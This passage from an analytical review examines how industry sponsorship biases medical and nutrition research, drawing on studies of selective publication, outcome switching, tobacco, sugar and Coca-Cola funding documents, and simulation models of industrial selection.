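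A success rate of 96% suggests that the sponsors had little doubt about the answer beforehand. The answer may still have been right, since drugs of the same type often work about equally well. Across all 319 trials, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (interval 1.6 to 4.7). But Flacco and colleagues compared trials of different drugs, so better products could explain some of the difference.

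### Comparing each drug with itself

Oostrom compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, using patients' measured symptoms rather than the wording of abstracts. Her main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 arms (groups of patients given the same treatment). She counts an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, supplied the data or had a tie to one of the authors. Wyeth made Effexor, so in its trials of Effexor against Prozac, only the Effexor arm counts as sponsored. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored arm, so much of the unsponsored evidence on a drug comes from trials sponsored by a rival company.

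Oostrom measures antidepressants by the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks, and antipsychotics by the average improvement on a symptom scale. Using these standard outcomes largely excludes the effects of outcome switching and upbeat wording from the estimate. Funding may therefore affect what doctors read more than Oostrom's figures suggest.

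Her method is a double difference, and the antidepressant paroxetine shows how it works:

| Paroxetine against placebo | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Paroxetine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by its maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not sponsored by its maker | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| Difference | | | 14 points |

Patients' response rate to the drug was 22 points higher in the sponsored trials (47% versus 25%). Their response to placebo was also 8 points higher, so something else about those trials or patients raised response rates in general. Subtracting the placebo difference removes that influence and leaves an effect of 14 points.

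Paroxetine illustrates the effect well but is weak evidence for it, because the unsponsored row comes from a single trial and the sponsored row from 29. Many of Oostrom's other comparisons also have only one trial on one side. The effect was positive in 4 of the 5 comparisons with placebo and in 27 of the 37 comparisons between two active drugs.

She then combines the pairs in a regression, which gives more weight to pairs with more trials. Sponsorship increases a drug's lead over the placebo or least effective arm by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average lead of 0.35. These standard deviations measure the spread across trial arms, so they aren't comparable with the more familiar ones that measure the spread across patients. A drug was also the most effective in its trial 28 percentage points more often when it was sponsored, compared with an average of 39%.

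For a given drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective, judging by how they did in other trials. This difference disappears when comparing only trials that tested the same pair of drugs.

### Timing, opposed interests and drug type

The estimate varies with the trials and controls that Oostrom uses. The intervals below follow from her standard errors.

| Trials compared | Effect of sponsorship, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Average lead |
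|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 0.35 |
| Adjusted for years since the drug's approval | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.35 |
| Only trials published after approval | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) | 0.43 |
| Weighted by number of patients | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 0.30 |
| Industry against non-industry | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27) | 0.41 |
| Industry against industry | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.46) | 0.30 |
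| Antidepressants only | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.35) | 0.36 |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 (-0.03 to 0.21) | 0.31 |

Sponsored trials of a given pair took place about four years earlier than unsponsored ones, which could account for some of the sponsorship effect. Regulators approve drugs that did well in early trials, and some of them did well partly by luck, so later trials would look worse whoever paid for them. Adjusting for years since approval reduces the effect by about a fifth, and dropping trials published before approval reduces it by about 15%, so early luck can explain only a small part of it.

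The effect is largest when Oostrom compares only industry trials with each other, which makes sense if sponsors influence results. A neutral funder has no reason to favour either drug, but each maker has a reason to favour its own, so switching from one maker to the other removes an incentive to favour one drug and adds an incentive to favour the other. The comparison also weakens the idea that company trials look better simply because companies are more competent than universities, since companies ran the trials on both sides. However, the two estimates are imprecise, and the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

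Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics alone isn't statistically significant, but they make up only about a quarter of the arms, and the estimate isn't significantly different from the one for antidepressants. Yet Heres and colleagues found that 90% of abstracts in their sample of antipsychotic trials favoured the sponsor. The two studies cover different trials, but another possible reason for the contrast is that companies influenced the choice of side effects to stress and the wording of abstracts more than the symptom scores. If so, Oostrom's measure would miss much of the bias in those papers.

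The method also misses new drugs. None of the antidepressants without a generic version had been tested against the same comparison drug under different sponsors. Doctors have the least independent evidence on these drugs, and they cannot use this method to judge how far to discount the company's results.

### The share due to trial design

Oostrom next asks whether sponsors designed trials that suited their drugs. For each drug, she estimates how its results vary with the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, the dropout rate and the patients' age, sex and initial severity. She then uses these features alone to predict how much better the sponsored arms would do. The predicted advantage is 0.006 standard deviations, or about 4% of the sponsorship effect.

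The interval around that 4% runs from -38% to 45%, so design could still explain nearly half of the effect. The patients' sex is missing for 45% of the published arms and the dose for 23%. Oostrom fills these gaps with averages, which makes any influence of sex or dose harder to detect. Her dose variable is the starting or minimum dose, so it would miss most of the problems Heres and colleagues criticized, such as a cap of 15 mg on olanzapine or a schedule that raises a rival drug's dose too slowly. Oostrom also notes that she can't observe how closely doctors monitored patients or how willing patients were to take their pills. Her result is a reason to doubt that companies gained much from longer trials or from older or sicker patients, but it is weak evidence about subtler choices of dose.

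### The share due to unpublished trials

The two reviews from which Oostrom built her dataset also found unpublished trials, and 77 of these had usable results, which let her check whether companies published selectively. Within the same drug pair, a lead larger by one standard deviation raised a sponsored arm's chance of publication by 15 percentage points. For unsponsored arms, the increase was 3 points and not statistically significant. Without matching by drug pair, the gap is much smaller, at about 9 points versus 6.

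In most of the unpublished trials, the effect even ran the other way, with sponsored drugs doing about 0.18 standard deviations worse than unsponsored ones. Restoring these trials to the record therefore shrinks the overall effect, but by how much depends on how many more are missing:

| Assumption about missing trials | Unpublished arms as a share of the data | Reduction in the effect |
|---|---|---|
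| No others are missing | 14% | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for 4 | 39% | About 50% |
| Each stands for 19, which makes the data four times as large as the published sample | 75% | About 90% |

The number four comes from a trial register. Oostrom found 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and her dataset contained results for only 23% of them. To reach the 90% figure, she assumes that the register lists every trial, that her dataset includes every registered trial that will ever be published, and that the missing trials resemble the 77 she has. She also applies a ratio from five years of antidepressant trials to antipsychotic trials and to trials going back decades.

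The second assumption is fairly well supported. Of 314 registered trials missing from her dataset, only 19 had results available anywhere. If the first assumption is wrong and some trials were never registered, even more are missing than she supposes. The third assumption is the weakest. In the 90% scenario, three-quarters of the data consist of 77 trials counted 19 times each. Companies may have withheld those 77 because the results were bad, but registered trials also go missing because they recruit too few patients or the researchers move on. Trials missing for those reasons would have more ordinary results, and adding them would reduce the effect by less.

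The ratio of four is also too high for at least some trials. Vastag reports in *Doctors not fully told of downside of antipsychotic drugs, study finds* that companies left 4 of 24 pre-approval antipsychotic trials unpublished, all with unflattering results, or about 1.2 trials conducted for each one published. But regulators see pre-approval trials, and most of Oostrom's arms come from trials published after approval, when a company can more easily drop a disappointing study unnoticed.

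Oostrom concludes that selective publication explains most of the effect. She also found that the effect shrank after 2005, when journals began to require trial registration, which fits that view. But only the 20% reduction relies solely on trials known to exist, and the 90% is better read as an upper estimate. Selective publication therefore explains some of the effect and possibly most of it, but doses and other design choices that she couldn't measure may also contribute substantially.

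## Trial plans and regulatory files compared with publications

Oostrom had to guess how many antidepressant trials were missing from her data. Researchers can avoid guessing by starting from a complete list of trials compiled before the results came in. Ethics committees hold one such list, because they approve each trial's written plan, or protocol, before the trial starts. Drug regulators hold another, covering the trials that companies run to win approval. Researchers search the journals for every trial on the list and check whether each article they find reports the plan's primary outcome as its main result.

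This method also rules out better products as an explanation for more favorable results, because researchers compare each trial with its own published version. The drug, dose and patients are the same in both.

### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, examined the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, fix the outcomes and methods of analysis in advance, and later hand over the raw data, so the files include failed trials. Turner and colleagues found 74 placebo-controlled trials and looked for a journal article on each. If database searches and enquiries found nothing, they sent the company a certified letter asking whether it had published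 the results.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles reported success in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials succeeded, or 51%. Eleven articles contradicted the FDA by presenting a different, positive result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine of those left out the planned primary outcome altogether.

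The articles also exaggerated the size of the benefit. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's files. The journals overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's files, so leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

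Turner and colleagues ignored articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. They also stress that every drug still beat placebo when they pooled its trials, so the journal articles had exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell from the files whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

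### Newer antidepressants

In a follow-up with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the trials were positive, much as before, and all 15 of those reached the journals as positive. Of the other 15, companies published 7 (47%) as the negative results they were. For the older drugs, the figure was 11%. (The follow-up counts 4 of 37 such trials for the older drugs, while the original paper counted 3 of 36.)

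The exaggeration of the benefit fell from 0.10 standard deviations for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones. The proportional improvement is smaller, because the newer drugs had less benefit to exaggerate. Their benefit was 0.24 in the files and 0.29 in print, an increase of about 21%, compared with 32% for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. However, the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this check leaves out many of the results that a company would most want to hide.

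All eight trials that failed the transparency test were of two drugs, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Five vilazodone trials and one desvenlafaxine trial were never published. Two more desvenlafaxine trials, both negative, were published only in a joint article with a positive main result. Under the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, combining the two trials gave an advantage over placebo of 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.08 to 0.28, which was not statistically significant. The article used a different method, which made the advantage significant.

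The trials of the two drugs approved in 2013 showed no sign of reporting bias. The sample included only four drugs, so the improvement could partly reflect which companies made them. Turner and colleagues think new registration and reporting rules played a major role, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had much the same effect.

### Changed outcomes in Denmark and in gabapentin trials

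Ethics committees review trial plans from universities and hospitals as well as companies. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the published articles from 102 trials with the plans that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. The plan or the article identified a primary outcome in 82 of these trials, and the two disagreed in a major way in 51 of them (62%). In 26 trials the article demoted a planned primary outcome, in 20 it left one out, and in 11 it introduced one the plan had not mentioned. None of the articles acknowledged the change.

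Asking the researchers was little help. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, and all 42 were wrong.

The changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest. Some discrepancies may have come from careless planning, since several plans did not include a stated primary outcome. The evidence of bias is stronger for how fully the articles reported each outcome. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting, meaning enough data for others to pool the result, were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant (interval 1.4 to 4.0). At that ratio, if articles fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes, they would fully report 71% of the significant ones.

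In trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, changes to the primary outcome mostly favored the drug. Doctors widely prescribed gabapentin for conditions that the FDA had not approved it for, and its manufacturer funded trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. Vedula and colleagues (2009) compared the company's internal plans and reports for 21 of these trials with the journal publications. According to NEJM Clinician, the primary outcome differed from the plan in 8 of the 12 published reports they could check. Of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles, 12 were new. Eight trials found a significant benefit from gabapentin, and in five of those the primary outcome had changed. When the planned outcome was not statistically significant, the company either changed it or did not report the trial in full, as one would expect if the results drove the changes.

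The documents came from lawsuits against Pfizer, which owned gabapentin, and NEJM Clinician notes that some of the researchers were involved in the litigation. Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and objected that the review grew out of a report written for the court case, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*. The objection is a good reason not to treat gabapentin as typical, because lawyers had already singled it out as suspect. It is a weaker reason to doubt the findings, because other people can compare the same plans with the same articles.

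### Study 329

Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in adolescents, shows how small a change to a planned outcome can be. SmithKline Beecham, the drug's maker, funded it in the 1990s. The researchers assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The plan named two primary outcomes: the change in the patient's total score on the Hamilton depression scale, and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

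Paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on either measure. About 67% of patients responded to paroxetine and 55% to the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. But if only patients with a final score of 8 or below are counted, the figures are 63% and 46%, a significant difference. Keller and colleagues reported this narrower measure in their 2001 article, along with three others on which paroxetine did better. They concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents.

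*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial's data according to the original plan. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, and neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the other drug tested, significantly beat the placebo on any planned measure of benefit. A trial of this size can't rule out a small benefit, but it gave no good grounds for calling paroxetine effective. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among patients on paroxetine. The 2001 article had grouped these under "emotional lability".

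Two members of the reanalysis team had done expert work for lawyers suing the manufacturer. This matters more for the findings on harm than for those on benefit, because classifying each harmful event required judgement, whereas the plan had already fixed the main measures of benefit.

### Correction letters to five leading journals

By 2015, public trial registers let outsiders make the same comparison soon after an article appeared. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks that autumn. All five journals were listed endorsers of CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if the article declares and explains the change.

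The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials (87%) with an undeclared discrepancy. One missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, and the team did not judge whether the changes affected the conclusions, so the 87% does not measure how many trials were misleading. In 13 trials (19%), the article left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious failing.

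The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* printed 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, seven in total. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. That comparison had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate register entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registers. Editors at both journals said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, but articles in the *New England Journal* included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes, and those in *JAMA* an average of 4.1.

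The *Annals* editors wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be wrong. This is a reasonable defence of changing an outcome, but Goldacre and colleagues had asked only that authors declare the change. In the *Annals* trials, authors had declared about 6% of the new outcomes. The editors also said they had reviewed the disputed articles and found nothing that would alter their interpretation. That may be true of those articles, but readers can't judge whether a change is harmless unless authors disclose it.

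### Switching under commercial and other sponsors

Goldacre and colleagues broke down their results by journal, not by sponsor, and the antidepressant and gabapentin studies covered only company trials. So none of this research can show whether companies switch outcomes more than other sponsors do.

In the Danish trials, primary outcomes changed in 31 of the 56 trials funded by industry alone (55%) and in 20 of the other 46 (43%), a risk ratio of about 1.3. The confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.9, so the difference could be due to chance. The count also treats 20 trials that never named a primary outcome as unchanged. Chan and colleagues found no significant link between funding and how selectively the articles reported their outcomes.

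Primary outcomes are also switched in publicly funded trials. Among 48 trials that Canada's federal health research agency funded in the 1990s, the primary outcome in the article differed from the plan in 40%, and again no article mentioned the change. Companies co-funded 20 of these trials, so the results do not reflect public funding alone. The 2017 Cochrane review found no difference between industry and other trials in selective outcome reporting.

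Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, looked at 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth removal. They could consult a plan for only 70. Leaving out unclear cases, they found discrepancies between plan and publication in 10 of 21 sponsored trials (48%) and 12 of 23 unsponsored ones (52%). These numbers are compatible with discrepancies being anywhere from half to 1.7 times as common in sponsored trials as in unsponsored ones.

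The timing of registration makes even this comparison doubtful. Of the unsponsored trials with a plan, 42% had registered it after enrolling patients, compared with 8% of the sponsored ones. Researchers who register a plan late can make it match the article because they already know which outcome worked. Switching may have been more common in the unsponsored trials than it looked.

Rufato and colleagues also report no association between sponsorship and positive results and describe this as an absence of sponsorship bias, but their figures aren't good evidence either way. Results were positive in 87% of the sponsored trials and 78% of the unsponsored ones. Their test compared four groups at once, including trials that disclosed nothing about funding. Comparing only the clearly sponsored and clearly unsponsored trials gives a difference of borderline significance. However, the sponsored trials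 were about three times as large, which makes a significant result easier to get, so the gap isn't good evidence of bias.

All of these comparisons count how often outcomes change, which may be the wrong measure. Suppose a company and a university each switch outcomes in 40% of their trials. If some of the university's changes favour the drug and others count against it, while the company's always favour its own drug, only the company's changes will consistently bias the literature in the drug's favour. Chan and colleagues did not record which treatment each change favoured. The gabapentin trials fit the company's pattern in this example, but there was no similar set of publicly funded gabapentin trials to compare them with.

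Unpublished trials pose a similar problem. Of 105 trials funded by the Canadian agency, 57 had no publication when researchers checked. For 40 of those, the investigators said that the trial was still running or that a paper was written or in progress. Only one blamed a lack of significant results. Turner and colleagues' findings are much harder to explain by delay, because nearly all the positive trials were published and most of the others weren't. The regulators' files are strong evidence that unfavourable results from company trials went unpublished or were presented as successes. But neither those files nor trial plans record who decided what to submit to journals and how to present it, so they can't show how much of this was the sponsors' doing.

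## What internal company documents show

A company's memos and letters sometimes show who made a decision about research and why. In mid-1992, Michael Ogden, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, proposed a nationwide survey of exposure to secondhand smoke. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, he wanted the industry to use it against an expected federal rule on smoke-free workplaces. Someone reading the published survey could not have learned this purpose, even by checking its methods.

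### How the tobacco files became public

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In the 1990s, US states sued the tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the 1998 settlements required the companies to publish online the documents they had handed over. Whistleblowers supplied other documents. Historians and health researchers have studied these files ever since.

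Internal company documents can settle questions that statistics can't. For example, a letter explaining why a company chose an author could show whether that author already doubted that passive smoking was harmful.

The archives mainly cover companies that were sued, so the lack of similar memos from other industries doesn't show that those industries behaved better. Even for tobacco, newer evidence often depends on leaks. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) is based on 24 documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, dating from 2012 to 2020.

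Historians also choose which papers to quote, and a striking memo may record an idea that the writer's bosses ignored. A memo is stronger evidence if the company then did what it proposed. Critics of the industry can have interests too. James Enstrom, whose work on secondhand smoke had been attacked, complained in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007) that a leading critic had not disclosed interests such as having testified in a 1998 trial against the tobacco companies.

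### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded the executives to fund science instead of shunning it, and to use the funding to amplify scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. The committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a research foundation the sugar industry formed in 1943.

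The Council's safeguard against industry influence was a scientific advisory board of outside researchers, who reviewed grant applications. But industry lawyers could bypass the board by selecting "special projects" for the Council to fund. In 2006, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used these projects to support scientists who could help them in court.

Lawyers also commissioned research outside the Council. In March 1994 a law firm representing Philip Morris ordered a report on cigarette additives from six toxicology experts, who concluded that the ingredients were "not hazardous under the conditions of use", according to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives*.

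### Distraction with accurate research

A sponsor can also mislead people by paying for research that is correct. Suppose ten papers examine whether smoke causes a lung disease, and ten examine other causes. If tobacco companies pay for 40 more papers on the other causes, smoke's share of the literature falls from a half to a sixth, even if every paper is accurate. The Council funded research on other possible causes of smokers' diseases, such as heredity.

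The tobacco industry created the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund outside research on secondhand smoke. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* lists the center's projects on smoke in the home. They included a $431,007 study of charcoal smoke and respiratory infections, an $806,892 study of the epidemiology and genetics of asthma, and a study of viruses that make asthma worse.

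Viruses and allergens do trigger asthma, and doctors need research on them. The Center also spent $389,805 on a study of what happened to asthmatic children when their parents stopped smoking, so it did not avoid the subject entirely. The list alone therefore can't prove an intention to distract, but it does show how a sponsor could distract people without interfering in any study.

### Firewalls that existed on paper

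The Center was formally separate from the companies, but company scientists could propose studies to it and serve on its board. Charles Green, who led R.J. Reynolds's research unit on secondhand smoke, had belonged to the industry group that recommended which outside projects to fund. After the Center replaced that group, he served on the Center's board. Ogden, who proposed the nationwide survey, also worked for Reynolds. The Center described his survey to its board as "a very significant enhancement" of an earlier Reynolds study of nine cities. A Reynolds project could therefore reach the public under the Center's name.

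The states' 1998 settlement dissolved both the Center and the Council. In 2006 Kessler barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains.

Philip Morris also funded outside scientists through its own External Research Program. Even strict outside review can't make such a programme fully independent, because reviewers who can reject weak proposals still can't make the company fund a strong one that threatens its business.

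Some researchers opposed accepting the money. At a 2004 meeting of a society for preventing tobacco-related disease, two posters acknowledged funding from the programme. They were the only such cases in the society's three-year history, and *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004) reports that its executive committee regretted them.

### The sugar industry's 1967 review

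Cristin Kearns found the sugar industry's papers by searching library and university archives. In 2016 she and her colleagues used them to show that the industry's Sugar Research Foundation had secretly paid Harvard scientists for a review that discounted evidence linking sugar to heart disease. The review was published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. Kearns and her colleagues reported that the foundation had set its objective, suggested articles to include and seen drafts.

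The historians Johns and Oppenheimer objected in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that this account got the order of events wrong. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their case. The Harvard group, led by Mark Hegsted, had just completed a study in which saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, which had funded the study. The sugar industry learned of the findings only later, and then paid the group to review the literature.

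Johns and Oppenheimer also argue that Hegsted's view was already dominant, and that the American Heart Association and the US government had accepted it. Food companies funded scientists on both sides, and nobody then required authors to disclose such money. Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the historians had relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary instead of the peer-reviewed papers they were criticising.

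The order of events is good evidence that sugar industry money did not create Hegsted's opinion, but much weaker evidence that the money had no effect. As Holman and Bruner argue, paying scientists who already agree with a sponsor can still strengthen one side of a debate.

Such funding was normal, which matters for judging the Harvard scientists' conduct but doesn't make their review more reliable. If anything, it casts doubt on more of the literature, because the National Dairy Council had paid for key studies behind the theory that fat was to blame. The claim that the review redirected government policy needs evidence from the policy-makers' side, and the historians have the stronger argument on that point.

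A second case is harder to explain as normal practice. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia and cancer*, from the same research team, describes documents suggesting that the foundation withheld unfavourable animal findings in 1970, including a possible link between bladder cancer and a diet of sugar rather than starch. These findings would not have established a danger to people, but withholding them would still be selective publication.

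### Coca-Cola's university contracts

Freedom-of-information laws can also be used to obtain company papers, but only from public bodies. Between 2015 and 2018, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sent 129 requests about Coca-Cola's links with public health researchers. It received 87,013 pages, including five research agreements with universities in the United States and Canada. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) compared these agreements with Coca-Cola's public promises that researchers had full control of their studies and that the company could not prevent publication.

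| Clause | What Coca-Cola could do | Limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Read papers and suggest changes before submission | Researchers could refuse, except over confidential information |
| Delay | Hold up publication to seek a patent or protect business information | 120 days in a South Carolina agreement |
| Approval | Withhold written consent to publish, in a Louisiana agreement | Applied only before the final report |
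| Termination | End a study without giving a reason | 15 days' notice in the South Carolina agreement |

Together, the last two clauses could work as a general veto, although no single clause gave Coca-Cola one. The Louisiana agreement also required researchers to hand over all unfinished work if the company ended the study. If early results had looked bad, Coca-Cola could have stopped the study before the final report, taken the data and refused consent to publish. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that it ever did this. It dropped one programme in South Carolina after months of silence, but nothing connected that decision to unfavourable findings.

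A termination clause might influence researchers even if the company never uses it, because they know their funding can stop at any time. Steele and colleagues raise this possibility, but the contracts alone can't confirm it.

The documents are stronger evidence that ordinary disclosure leaves out important terms. One article from the South Carolina project described its funding as an "unrestricted research grant", but the university's compliance director wrote in an email that the studies were not unrestricted. Researchers could sometimes get better terms by asking. At the University of Toronto, John Sievenpiper objected to a clause letting Coca-Cola "approve (or reject)" communications about the grant, and the company replaced it with a promise to consult in good faith.

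Coca-Cola told Nutrition Insight that the documents concerned research from before 2016, and repeated to The BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication. All five agreements predate the principles it adopted in 2016, but on its website Coca-Cola applied the same assurances to research going back to 2010. U.S. Right to Know also has interests. Its co-director, Gary Ruskin, co-wrote the study, and its largest listed donor is the Organic Consumers Association. But it posted the contracts online, so readers can check the clauses.

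Coca-Cola's published lists of the researchers it funded were far from complete. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* found that 128 studies declaring Coca-Cola funding had 471 authors who were on none of the lists. Studies the company funded also tended to emphasise physical activity over sugar or calorie intake, another example of influence through the choice of question.

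### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation described itself as independent and said it would develop its own research agenda before inviting proposals. Its stated aim was to end smoking, partly through "harm reduction", which includes moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Philip Morris International sells heated tobacco, so the foundation could choose its own projects and still serve the company's interests.

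*Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, written by critics who reviewed the foundation's governing documents, reports that the company funded the foundation on the condition that it work towards these goals. The foundation's president appointed the board members, who each received $50,000 a year. According to *Heated tobacco products*, the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada refused to work with the foundation in January 2018. *Public health round-up* records that the World Health Organization (WHO) rejected a partnership in 2019.

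These refusals were a response to the source of the money, before the foundation had produced much research to judge. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, later examined the research it had funded. Several of the foundation's literature reviews relied on tobacco-funded studies without saying so and did not explain how the reviewers had selected studies. One systematic review did not list the studies it included. Including industry research was reasonable, because much of the research on newer nicotine products comes from the industry, but without the list readers could not tell how far the review's conclusions depended on that research.

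The company ended the agreement in 2023 with a final payment of $140 million, and the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. The foundation says it does not seek or accept tobacco money, but its bylaws would still permit it to do so, according to Tobacco Tactics' critical profile, *Global Action to End Smoking*. The foundation's conflict-of-interest policy requires people to disclose stakes of 5% or more in tobacco or nicotine companies. Even 1% of a major tobacco company can be worth over a billion dollars, so almost nobody will have to disclose a stake under this rule.

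The final payment removed one source of pressure, because Philip Morris International can no longer threaten to stop paying. But Global Action still relies mostly on money the company already gave it, and had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026), a brief by the campaign group Expose Tobacco, reports that Global Action's grants fell from 60 in 2022 to 38 in 2025 and that the organization has found no major new donor.

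In October 2026 Global Action to End Smoking, which still calls itself independent, announced a new grant to help people with substance use disorders stop smoking. Its largest grantee in 2025 was Knowledge-Action-Change, a British group that promotes harm reduction and has received more than $13.5 million from the foundation since 2017. After the company's payments ended, the foundation continued to support groups it had chosen while the company was funding it.

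## Models of how selection biases a literature without fraud

A sponsor can mislead people by choosing which researchers to fund or which results to publicise, even if every researcher is honest. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of this in which researchers follow fixed rules and nobody fakes data. Such a model can show that selection is enough to mislead people under stated assumptions, but not how often this happens in practice.

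### Funding researchers whose methods already suit the sponsor

Holman and Bruner call it industrial selection when a company funds researchers whose methods already favour its product. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* simulates 20 researchers trying to find out whether patients do better with or without a drug. In truth, 50% of patients do well without the drug and 45% do well with it. A class of heart drugs inspired the simulation. Companies tested these drugs by their effect on heart rhythm, but the drugs turned out to kill patients.

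Each round of the simulation works like this:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better. Some can test more patients than others, from 50 to 100 a round.
2. The researchers revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.
3. The company looks at the researchers' methods, which differ in what they count as a success. One method might record a 43% success rate for the drug and another 49%. In the main simulations, the company pays for extra patients for everyone whose method would record more than 48%.
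4. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces them copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who tests many patients.

Company money never changes anyone's method, but it strongly affects who trains the newcomers. Suppose 5 of the 20 researchers have methods that favour the drug, and everyone tests 75 patients a round. Without company money, those five train 25% of newcomers. If the company pays for 100 extra patients for each of them, they train 44%. Once 10 researchers use such methods and get the same funding, they train 70%.

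In Holman and Bruner's model, company funding made researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced their chances further. If everyone used the same method, funding had no such effect, because the company had no reason to prefer one researcher to another. Large differences in method could lead researchers to the wrong answer even without a company, so the company worsened an existing weakness.

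They then added a public funder that supports anyone who tests more than 75 patients a round. Initially, about half of the researchers without company money test that many, compared with about 90% of those the company funds if it pays for 20 extra patients each. In the simulations, public money therefore went disproportionately to company-funded researchers and made the bias worse. The results improved considerably when the public funder didn't count the patients that the company had paid for. But a real public funder could do this only if it knew which work the company had paid for, and researchers often don't disclose that.

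A lottery among sound proposals would avoid the problem, because researchers would no longer receive more money for past output. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) consider lotteries because of a related concern that rewarding researchers for frequent publication spreads poor methods, even if nobody behaves strategically.

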